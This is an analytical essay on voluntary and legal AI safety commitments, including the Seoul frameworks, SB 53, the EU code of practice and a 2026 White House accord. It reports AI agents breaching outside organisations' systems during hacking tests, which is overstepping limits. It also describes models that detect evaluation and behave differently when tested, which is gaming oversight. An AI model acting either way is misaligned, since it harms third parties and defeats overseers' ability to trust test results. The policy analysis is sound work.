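Some of the high scores are also misleading. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, partly because the eight companies that made no audio or visual models passed automatically. Four of the 30 indicators covered this marking, so such a company could gain 13 percentage points without taking any action. All 16 companies received a point for joining a forum that shares information, because they all belonged to the same government consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreements that let a federal institute examine their models.

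The study measures what companies disclosed, so it is a better guide to the programme's credibility than to its effect on safety. More than a year after most of the companies signed, an outsider could confirm only about half of what the average signatory had promised. Companies' own claims were not always enough to confirm that they had kept a promise. Salesforce, for example, cited its reward scheme for reporting flaws as evidence that it had kept one of its promises, but did not say whether the scheme covered its AI systems.

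### Seoul and the self-set threshold

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made more specific promises to the British and South Korean governments. The signatories included Chinese, French, Korean and Emirati companies as well as American ones. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

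In its framework, a company had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. These terms were more definite than any in the White House commitments.

Under the Seoul commitments, each company set its own thresholds. One developer could decide to stop if its model can break into a small firm's computers, and another only if its model can shut down a national power grid. Both would have kept their promise, although the second may never have to stop. Companies agreed to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, but the commitments gave nobody the power to reject a threshold as too lax.

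In 2024 there was a reasonable case for letting companies set their own thresholds, because nobody knew where the thresholds should be. A government picking one set for everybody might easily have picked badly. Letting companies try different approaches could reveal which ones worked, provided that companies later copied the best of them.

Anthropic had published the first version of its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI released its own that December, according to *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). Many of the others waited for the deadline. Wildeford, writing from the French summit, listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, the Emirati company G42 and xAI, whose framework was still a draft.

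Four more companies had signed since Seoul, making 20 in all. A month after the deadline, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's later list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still had 12 in December 2025, ten of them from the original 16 signatories. Of the other six, four had published nothing (Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) also found 12 developers with frameworks.

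The deadline probably helped, since *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced over half of the frameworks that year. But a company that missed it lost at most some reputation, and by then the summit that had put companies under pressure was over.

### What the frameworks contain

Publishing a framework is a low bar if the framework promises little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. These figures are not comparable with Wang and colleagues' White House scores, which measure companies against their own promises rather than an outside ideal.

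Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal may be too demanding for such a young industry. But companies could have scored much higher by copying each other. In their analysis, a company that adopted the best practice from every published framework would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the best practices together would have scored 75% and the median was 20%. However, many of the frameworks were less than a year old, and the companies may not have had time to learn from one another.

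Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps, including a pause in development. Their frameworks often left unclear who would make the final decision. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. Outsiders reading such a framework could not predict what the company would do when a model reached a threshold, and might not be able to tell afterwards whether the company had kept its word.

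Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, found similar gaps when they compared five of the frameworks with international risk management standards. The companies often did not explain why they had chosen a threshold, or how likely and how severe the harm would be at that level. But the frameworks also had useful features that general standards rarely include, such as model testing by outside experts. Existing standards were abstract, and committees updated them too slowly for AI. So a sponsor who wanted to set a demanding first bar in 2024 could not simply have adopted one from another industry.

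### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company that sets its own bar can also lower it. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic originally pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

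Anthropic's reason was competitive pressure. If a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take its customers and researchers and build the dangerous system anyway. The public would then face much the same risk, and the careful developer would have less influence.

The model of an AI race described above partly supports this argument, because its successful developers dropped their precautions when a rival refused to promise any. But those developers could also punish a rival that cheated. Anthropic has no comparable way to punish its competitors, so making its own pledge conditional does not by itself give them a reason to be careful.

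One objection is that the pledge mattered most when competitors were close behind, because a company in a tight race will be tempted to carry on. A company with a comfortable lead can easily pause even without a pledge. On this view, Anthropic removed the pledge for the situation in which the public had most reason to want it.

Two months before the change, Stelling and colleagues had criticised several companies for measuring their risks against those of competitors, because this could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose three developers would each accept a 1% chance of a disaster and a fourth would accept 5%. If the first three allow themselves to match any close rival, all four may end up accepting 5%.

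Wildeford describes an earlier reversal at Google, which announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Google removed that commitment in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. He allows that the change may have been justified, but points out that companies can abandon such promises whenever they like and may suffer no consequences.

Anthropic's critics have the stronger case on credibility. Anyone who took the 2023 policy as assurance that Anthropic would pause now knows that the company could withdraw that assurance by publishing a new version, as any company can with a framework it writes for itself. Anthropic could still be right that pausing alone would have achieved little, but that depends on how its rivals would have responded, which nobody has had a chance to observe.

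### Changes that companies did not announce

Anthropic at least made its revision easy to examine. Zhu found that Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of every new version since version 2.2, showing each change. Other companies gave prose summaries or lists of selected changes. xAI revised its framework four times without saying what had changed.

At Seoul, companies promised to be open about changes to their approach and to give their reasons. Zhu followed 710 individual commitments through 12 revisions. For each change that altered what a company had to do, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn of the change.

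Companies' accounts of changes to their commitments did not clearly identify the change in 64% of cases, or in 30% if mentioning the general type of commitment is enough. Companies failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Several had replaced a published file with a different text under the same version label, so two readers could have different texts of the same version.

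The direction of the changes matters more to a sponsor, and Zhu found that 75% of them weakened or removed a commitment. This is the best available evidence on whether companies raise the bars they set for themselves, and it suggests that they more often lower them.

The figure warrants some caution. A language model from Anthropic's Claude family helped with the first round of coding, and no other person independently repeated Zhu's judgements. When a change made a commitment stricter in one way and looser in another, Zhu counted it as weaker, which pushes the figure up. A minor edit also counts as much as the loss of a major promise. The figure does not depend on Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause, however, because Zhu did not trace that revision.

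Some weakening may also have been sensible. A company that sets a threshold before it has much experience will sometimes find that the threshold is in the wrong place or that a required test provides no useful information. Outsiders can distinguish such corrections from backsliding only if the company says what it changed and why. When Zhu's accounts leave out most of the weaker commitments, readers have good reason to suspect backsliding.

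### When frameworks became a legal duty

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act turned voluntary frameworks into a legal duty, which gives advocates of an incremental start a strong reply to critics. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union's code of practice for AI developers also refers to frameworks.

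Stelling and colleagues add that SB 53 covers models that a company uses internally, and that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Large developers covered by the law cannot opt out of it, as they could opt out of the Seoul commitments by not signing. California passed its law a little over two years after the first framework appeared, whereas the American offshore regulator made RP 75 compulsory only after 17 years and a disaster.

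It is harder to say how much the voluntary start contributed to this. Legislators could require frameworks partly because companies had already shown what one looked like, and a company that had published one would have found it awkward to call the idea unworkable. But without the frameworks, legislators might have written a stricter law, or none at all. Because we can't observe that alternative, the laws are only suggestive evidence for starting with a low bar.

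SB 53 also raised the bar unevenly. It made publication compulsory and added a fine, but companies still choose their own thresholds, which gives them a reason to be vague. A regulator can check whether a developer kept a promise to stop work when a model passes a particular test, but a developer that promises only to "consider" stopping has almost nothing to violate. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The fine is probably also small compared with what a frontier developer could lose by delaying an important model.

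Some companies have written separate documents to comply with the law. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu observes that the framework's commitment to explain material changes within 30 days follows the wording of California's SB 53 almost exactly. Anthropic has withdrawn the framework's three earlier versions, so readers can see the company's list of changes but cannot check it. OpenAI's governance framework uses California's definitions of risk, according to CIO Dive.

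Companies may have good legal reasons for keeping the documents apart, but someone who has heard of a company's best-known safety policy could easily assume that California enforces it. If the company commits to less in the legal document, that person will overestimate what the law requires.

Zhu argues that SB 53 requires the wrong kind of explanation when a company changes its framework. The company must publish the new text with a justification, but it does not have to list what it changed. It could truthfully write that it had updated its tests to reflect new research, without mentioning that it had also dropped a promise to use outside testers. Zhu would require a list of every changed commitment. This would take companies very little work, since they already know what they have changed, and it would not restrict what they could change.

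### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (AFP, 2026) describes how widely they cooperated. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency, 2026).

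The voluntary programmes already covered hacking. The White House commitments had asked companies to test for it in 2023, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* lists cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour among the frameworks' main subjects. But the frameworks dealt mainly with how companies would test and control a model before releasing it, and in these incidents the tests gave the agents an opportunity to do harm. A company could therefore have caused a breach while following the most basic advice in any of these programmes, which was to test its models.

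The frameworks also gave little detail on how to keep control of a model that acts against its developer's wishes. Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 that companies mostly described research they hoped to do, with few specific safeguards. This weakness in the written promises does not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic broke its own framework. To establish that, an investigator would have to compare what the framework required at the time with what staff did.

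Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* argues that the Hugging Face attack should end "the illusion that voluntary industry initiatives are a substitute for government oversight". Public Citizen is a campaign group that wants Congress to require safety tests, independent audits and incident reports. Its policy argument is fair, but the attack is weak evidence that people had held this illusion, because the victims of a breach need not have relied on the attacker's safety policy.

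### Who had relied on the promises

The White House offered reassurance in 2023 when it listed the promises to test models and share information under the heading "Ensuring Products are Safe Before Introducing Them to the Public". Tests can show that a product is dangerous, but they do not make it safe, and the commitments did not require a company to act on a bad result. Someone who read only the heading would have thought too highly of the programme.

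The administration does not seem to have concluded that the voluntary commitments were enough, though. In the same announcement, it said that it was preparing an executive order on AI and would pursue legislation. It issued the order, but the next administration rescinded it, while the voluntary commitments stayed in place. Much of the government action that the commitments were meant to lead to was gone, but this was because of an election, and there is little sign that the commitments caused the reversal.

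California's legislators built a law around the frameworks. This is nearly the opposite of false reassurance, because believing that the companies had the risk under control would have given them less reason to pass a law. Elsewhere, the frameworks may have made a law seem less urgent. The survey experiments on voluntary environmental programmes suggest that this can happen, but nobody has shown that it happened with AI frameworks.

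The studies by Wang, Stelling, Ziosi and Zhu examined only what companies wrote, so they cannot settle whether readers were falsely reassured. Better evidence would be a contract in which a customer accepted a framework in place of its own checks, or a legislator's citation of the frameworks when voting against a bill. After the Karachi fire, KiK said openly that it had relied on outside audits. A similar statement from a bank or hospital that had bought an AI system would be more useful evidence about false reassurance than another score for the frameworks.

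The developers are another possible audience. They presumably ran the hacking tests believing that the agents could not reach outside systems, and they were wrong. Their mistake was to trust a technical barrier, which does not show that they trusted their frameworks too much.

A framework could also, less visibly, mislead the company that wrote it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. A model might then stay below a threshold during a test and exceed it in ordinary use. The company would have followed its framework exactly, but the good test result would tell its managers little about the model they were about to release.

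## The European code and the White House accord: a detailed bar and a two-page one

Four of the largest American AI developers have joined two safety programmes with very different first bars. In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which covers models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. It has about 40 pages on safety and security alone. The White House accord of September 2026 has one page of text and one of signatures. The two programmes attracted about the same number of developers, although a sponsor might expect the shorter text to attract many more.

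This is largely because the code has a law behind it. The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and the code gives them one way to meet those duties. A company that refuses to sign the code still has to obey the Act, whereas one that refuses the accord doesn't have to do anything.

### What the code's safety chapter requires

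The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all makers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter applies only to makers of models with "systemic risk" under the Act. A model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Few companies use that much computation to train a model.

A company that signs this chapter must write a framework for managing risks and give it to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. It must review the framework at least once a year and list what it changed and why. Zhu recommended something similar for California. The company must also protect its model weights against thieves and disloyal employees.

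For each model, the company must assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. It must also look for others. It defines tiers of risk in advance, tests the model against them, and decides whether the risk is acceptable after allowing a margin for error. If the risk is too high, the company must reduce it before going ahead. It then explains its decision to the AI Office in a report on the model.

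Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The second exception was reasonable in 2025, when there were few evaluators, but it gives a company little reason to search hard.

Under the European code, companies must report serious incidents to the authorities within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The White House accord has no comparable deadlines.

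Despite this detail, a company that signs the code still chooses its own risk tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable, as it did under the Seoul commitments, but it now has to justify those choices to officials who can challenge them. Customers and the rest of the public get much weaker evidence of safety than regulators do, because companies need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where this would help to assess or reduce the risks.

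### How the drafts changed

Independent experts wrote the code, with comments from about 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups. The experts published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text came out more than two months after the Act's deadline.

The drafters retreated most clearly on discrimination. The second draft required every developer of the largest models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies only had to consider. Some members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the drafters were narrowing a law Parliament had already passed.

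Most of the pressure over the European code came from those who wanted looser rules. Meta said in February 2025 that it would not sign the draft, and the American government later urged the European Commission to drop the code. Shortly before publication, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked for a two-year delay to much of the AI Act. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the biggest developers had better access to the drafters than other participants.

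The effect of the lobbying is hard to judge. The drafters may have moved discrimination because it fits badly into a system that sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. The core of the safety chapter survived, including risk tiers, outside evaluators and reports to the AI Office. The changes also failed to win over Meta.

### What a signature is worth

A signatory can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the Act until Europe has formal technical standards for these models. A company that doesn't sign must prove compliance another way, and the Commission has warned that it may ask such companies for more information. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. For the first year, the AI Office promised to work with signatories that had not yet put everything into practice, rather than treat them as having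 broken their commitments.

This changes the joining decision in the worked model, where staying out cost a firm nothing. Suppose following the code costs a developer 10, while proving compliance another way costs 8 and the extra risk of a dispute with the Commission adds 4. Staying out then costs 12, so the developer will sign even if no customer has heard of the code.

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had about two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. But many of the others were small firms whose models were far below the size at which the safety chapter applies, so the total is a poor measure of how many companies accepted the demanding part of the code. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list.

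Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright chapter an overreach. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The Act's duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine a model or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk. As a last resort, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Companies that released models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

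The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $100 billion could pay up to $3 billion. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

These powers apply to Meta as much as to the companies that signed. The code is voluntary only as a way to comply, so a company gains much less by refusing it than by refusing an ordinary voluntary programme.

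The Commission could still be falsely reassured. It has said that it will supervise signatories mainly by monitoring whether they follow the code, which saves effort if the code is a good guide to safety. But the EPA inspected members of its 33/50 programme less often after they joined, with little proof that they had become cleaner. The AI Office could make a similar mistake by scrutinising a company less because it writes excellent reports. The risk depends largely on whether the office examines some models itself.

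### Four layers of control on one page

The White House accord followed a summer in which several developers' models broke into outside systems. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Anthropic reported four such cases and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. The accord commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of "controls and audits".

The accord's first layer is a set of internal controls. Each company must monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also make sure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal. This requirement directly addresses the incidents that led to the accord, and it applies during training as well as after release. But the accord does not specify how dangerous a model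 must be before a company has to stop work on it.

In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls are working and that someone fixes any problems. The text does not require this team to be separate from the people who run the controls, and it does not protect an employee who reports bad news.

The third layer brings in an independent "external auditor or evaluator". An auditor usually checks whether a company follows its own procedures, while an evaluator might spend weeks trying to make a model misbehave. A company could apparently satisfy the accord by hiring either.

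Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company deals with what they find. The committee may have little real independence where one person controls the company. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and can replace directors who disagree with him.

The accord's combination of internal controls, independent testing and board oversight is sensible, and each layer could catch mistakes in the one before. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that banks, manufacturers and health care companies routinely rely on the same combination. But the accord sets no common test, and each developer decides how its own controls are intended to work, so a developer with weak controls could pass an audit that found them "operating as intended".

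The accord also does not require companies to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS, so a customer might never learn that an auditor had found serious faults. Mondaq adds that no federal agency supervises compliance and that there is no government certification. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalties, so the main sanction is public embarrassment, which is weak when the results are private.

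### The milestones of 3 December

The White House's AI task force later adopted a charter, in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), and its members met the six companies on 3 December.

The companies are to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They will also announce "a roadmap and timeline" for their technical controls by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. CNA reports a softer commitment on boards, under which each company "will aim" to have its committee meet by then to review compliance.

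These dates improve on the September text because outsiders can at least ask on 1 January whether each company has an auditor. But the companies have promised only a timetable for the technical controls, and they can write it themselves. Those controls are the part most likely to stop a model from breaking into somebody's computers.

The order of the steps is also awkward, because the auditors arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to apply. If a company asks its new auditor to help write the standards, the auditor will later be judging its own advice. A board committee that meets in mid-January could review the company's compliance before any minimum standards exist.

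### What the signatories and their critics say

Zuckerberg has been the accord's most visible defender among the signatories. At the White House he stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that earlier in September he had argued that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace.

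This is partly true, because a company whose model gives customers dangerous advice or deletes their files will lose business. But the owners of the computer systems that AI agents broke into in 2026 were often not the developer's customers, so the developer did not bear all the harm. Chemical companies under Responsible Care seem to have made more progress on accidents, which cost them a lot, than on emissions, which mostly affected their neighbours. Developers' natural incentive to prevent a model from attacking strangers may be similarly weak.

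The accord's supporters can also argue that it establishes useful habits quickly without setting technical rules that might soon be outdated. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord is an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety itself. According to the text, it may also eventually make sense to turn the accord's steps into law. On this view, the accord is a first step and can reasonably be brief.

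Another signatory, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, was more guarded. On the day of the signing, he said the risks were very real and that how to address them was "still under discussion", according to the Associated Press. Earlier that month he had called for outside evaluators with permanent access to check developers' safety measures, which is much more than the accord requires.

Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, objected that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing when the consequences of incidents would grow with the models' abilities. Both criticisms are about relying on the accord alone, so audits and board committees could still be useful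 as part of a stricter scheme.

### Who may call themselves an auditor

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, makes a narrower criticism that would be easier to fix. The accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from rules that required accreditation. But the gap is plain from the accord's text, and the garment industry's experience suggests it matters, since RINA certified Ali Enterprises without ever visiting the factory.

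Desai describes an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope, runs the agreed tests and issues a favourable report, which customers may then take as approval of the whole system. The evaluator has done nothing dishonest, much as a social auditor in Bangladesh could report truthfully on pay and working hours in a building that was about to collapse. Desai wants assessors to disclose their business relationships with a developer before starting, use defined criteria, and state clearly in their reports what they did not examine.

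A developer's freedom to choose its auditor could also weaken the results. Suppose a careless developer has a 30% chance of a clean report from any one auditor. If it can privately sound out three auditors and hire the most favourable, and their judgements are independent, its chance rises to about 66%. Even auditors who aren't corrupt could contribute to this problem if they know that a harsh auditor may not be hired again.

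### Grading how thorough an audit is

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published eight months before the accord, proposes a way to show such differences. It sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier developers, including those up to a year behind the leaders. Level 2 requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

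At Level 4, an auditor could rule out that the company was hiding something important. Neither Level 3 nor Level 4 is feasible yet, and Brundage and colleagues want companies and governments to fund the research that would make them feasible.

The accord does not mention these levels, but its third layer seems to need at least Level 2. The auditor has to judge whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work, and tests of one model cannot show this because it depends on the organisation. A company that bought a Level 1 audit might technically keep its promise without learning whether its controls would have stopped the summer's incidents.

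A graded system would suit an incremental start. The six companies could require Level 1 at first and publish a date for moving to Level 2, so firms would know the later bar before joining. This would ease the fear of later tightening that Potoski and Prakash describe. It would also help outsiders, as long as the level appeared next to every claim that a company had passed.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods before people move between developers and audit firms, and research into ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they check. Audit findings would lapse when the facts behind them changed. Such expiry matters more for AI than for a factory, because a developer may update its model within weeks of the audit.

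The proposal also has supporters with a stake in it. Several of its many contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. The levels have not been tried as a formal scheme, so nobody knows whether two auditors would give the same company the same level.

### A standards body without a government behind it

Someone would have to run such a scheme. In September OpenAI said that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the plan, that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight.

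Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes reports that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. It could therefore supply much of what the accord lacks. But its enforcement powers are still unclear, and Meta, xAI and Nvidia are not among the companies planning it.

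The companies modelled the new authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private body that can fine and expel its members, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals. A firm generally cannot sell securities to the American public without belonging to FINRA. An AI developer, by contrast, could leave the new authority after a dispute and keep operating, unless customers, insurers or the government insisted on membership.

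The companies initially wanted federal oversight. According to Stan, that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Without federal oversight, the authority would resemble the early Responsible Care programme more than FINRA.

Competition law is another difficulty, as it was for the chemical association. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He feared that they would use safety standards to keep out smaller competitors. The fear is reasonable, since a certificate that costs several million dollars would burden a new firm much more than Google. It is also a reason for the government to supervise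 the authority, because an official can ask whether each requirement makes models safer or only makes entry more expensive.

Elon Musk suggested instead that rival developers test each other's models before release. This is the closest any signatory has come to proposing the kind of peer review used in the nuclear industry. Rivals would have the skill and the motive to find faults, but they might also exaggerate problems to delay a competitor's product.

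### Making the promises enforceable

A legislature can make audits compulsory, as Illinois has done for AI with SB 315. Such a law closes a gap in the accord, which lets a company avoid an audit by declining to sign or by withdrawing later. The quality of the audit still depends on how the law defines who may act as an auditor, what the audit covers and who sees the result. If these points are vague, a developer can comply with the same narrow, lenient assessment it might have bought under the accord.

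The FTC might be able to enforce some of the accord's promises without a new law. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated a broken public promise, such as one in a privacy policy, as deception. If a company advertised that an independent auditor had approved its safety controls when none had, the FTC would have a fairly simple case.

Most of the accord would be much harder to enforce in this way. A promise of "robust" controls is so vague that it would be hard to show a company had broken it. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook (now Meta) paid no fine when it settled charges over its privacy promises in 2012, but it paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking the resulting order. An AI developer could therefore have one serious failure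 before it faced a fine.

Publishing the minimum standards would help, because the FTC could compare a company's conduct with a definite text. But companies that expect enforcement may write vaguer ones, as some seem to have done in their frameworks. The president also appointed the FTC's leaders, and they may hesitate to pursue companies over an accord he signed.

Other governments may act first. In November 2026 Australia announced plans to legislate safety duties for every frontier AI company operating there. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that companies would have to allow independent evaluations of their models, report incidents rapidly and publish their safety frameworks, and that these duties would be enforced by a new regulator and "significant penalties". The government has not yet published a bill, a starting date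 or a definition of the models the law would cover.

The Australian plan followed a review of an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. The government called the company's disclosure inadequate. The accord, then six weeks old, evidently had not persuaded Australian ministers that the developers were dealing with the problem themselves. A developer that has to admit independent evaluators to operate in Australia or Europe would also find it easier to accept similar ones at home.

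### How much the bar explains who signed

The table compares the companies on the Commission's first list with those that signed the accord. It leaves out the smaller signatories of the code.

| Company | European safety chapter, August 2025 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Signed | Signed |
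| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| Nvidia | Not on the list | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Did not sign |
| Microsoft | Signed | Did not sign |
| Mistral | Signed | Did not sign |

Seven of the nine companies accepted the demanding European chapter and six accepted the accord. On these numbers alone, the higher bar did not reduce participation. But the comparison is unfair to the accord, because its signatories were the executives who came to one meeting in Washington, which a French company had no particular reason to attend. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so its absence from the European list also proves little.

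Meta is the only large developer known to have refused the European code and joined the White House accord. The difference in the bars may well have influenced its decisions. Meta complained that the code went further than the law, and signing it would have exposed the company to detailed questions about its models. The accord required no reports to a regulator and allowed Meta to help write the standards later.

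But law and politics also made the code easier to refuse than the accord. Meta could refuse the code and stay in the European market, since it could try to prove in another way that it complied with the Act. It also had the support of the American government, which opposed the code. Refusing the accord would have meant turning down the president in front of Meta's main competitors to avoid a few promises that carried no penalty.

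The timing also differed. When Meta refused the code in July 2025, the public had not yet heard of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems. By September 2026, Meta had disclosed an incident of its own and the heads of several rival developers had publicly called for a slower pace, so a refusal would have attracted much more attention. After Rana Plaza, many clothing brands signed an agreement whose terms they had rejected a year earlier, so the accord's low bar may not be why Meta changed its position.

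xAI's choice is more informative because it involved one code, one government and one date. The company rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright and accepted the one on safety, which was by far the longest. The safety bar was evidently not too high for xAI, whatever it thought of the rest. If sponsors had insisted on all three chapters or nothing, they might have lost its signature on safety because of a dispute about copyright.

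The minimum standards due in January could provide a better test of why Meta refused to sign the European code in 2025. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have already agreed to risk tiers, outside evaluators and deadlines for reporting incidents under that code. They could propose the same requirements for the accord without taking on many new obligations. If Meta stayed in the accord under those standards, its earlier refusal probably had more to do with law, politics and timing than with the height of the bar. If it left, or if the others weakened the standards to keep it, the bar probably mattered a good deal.
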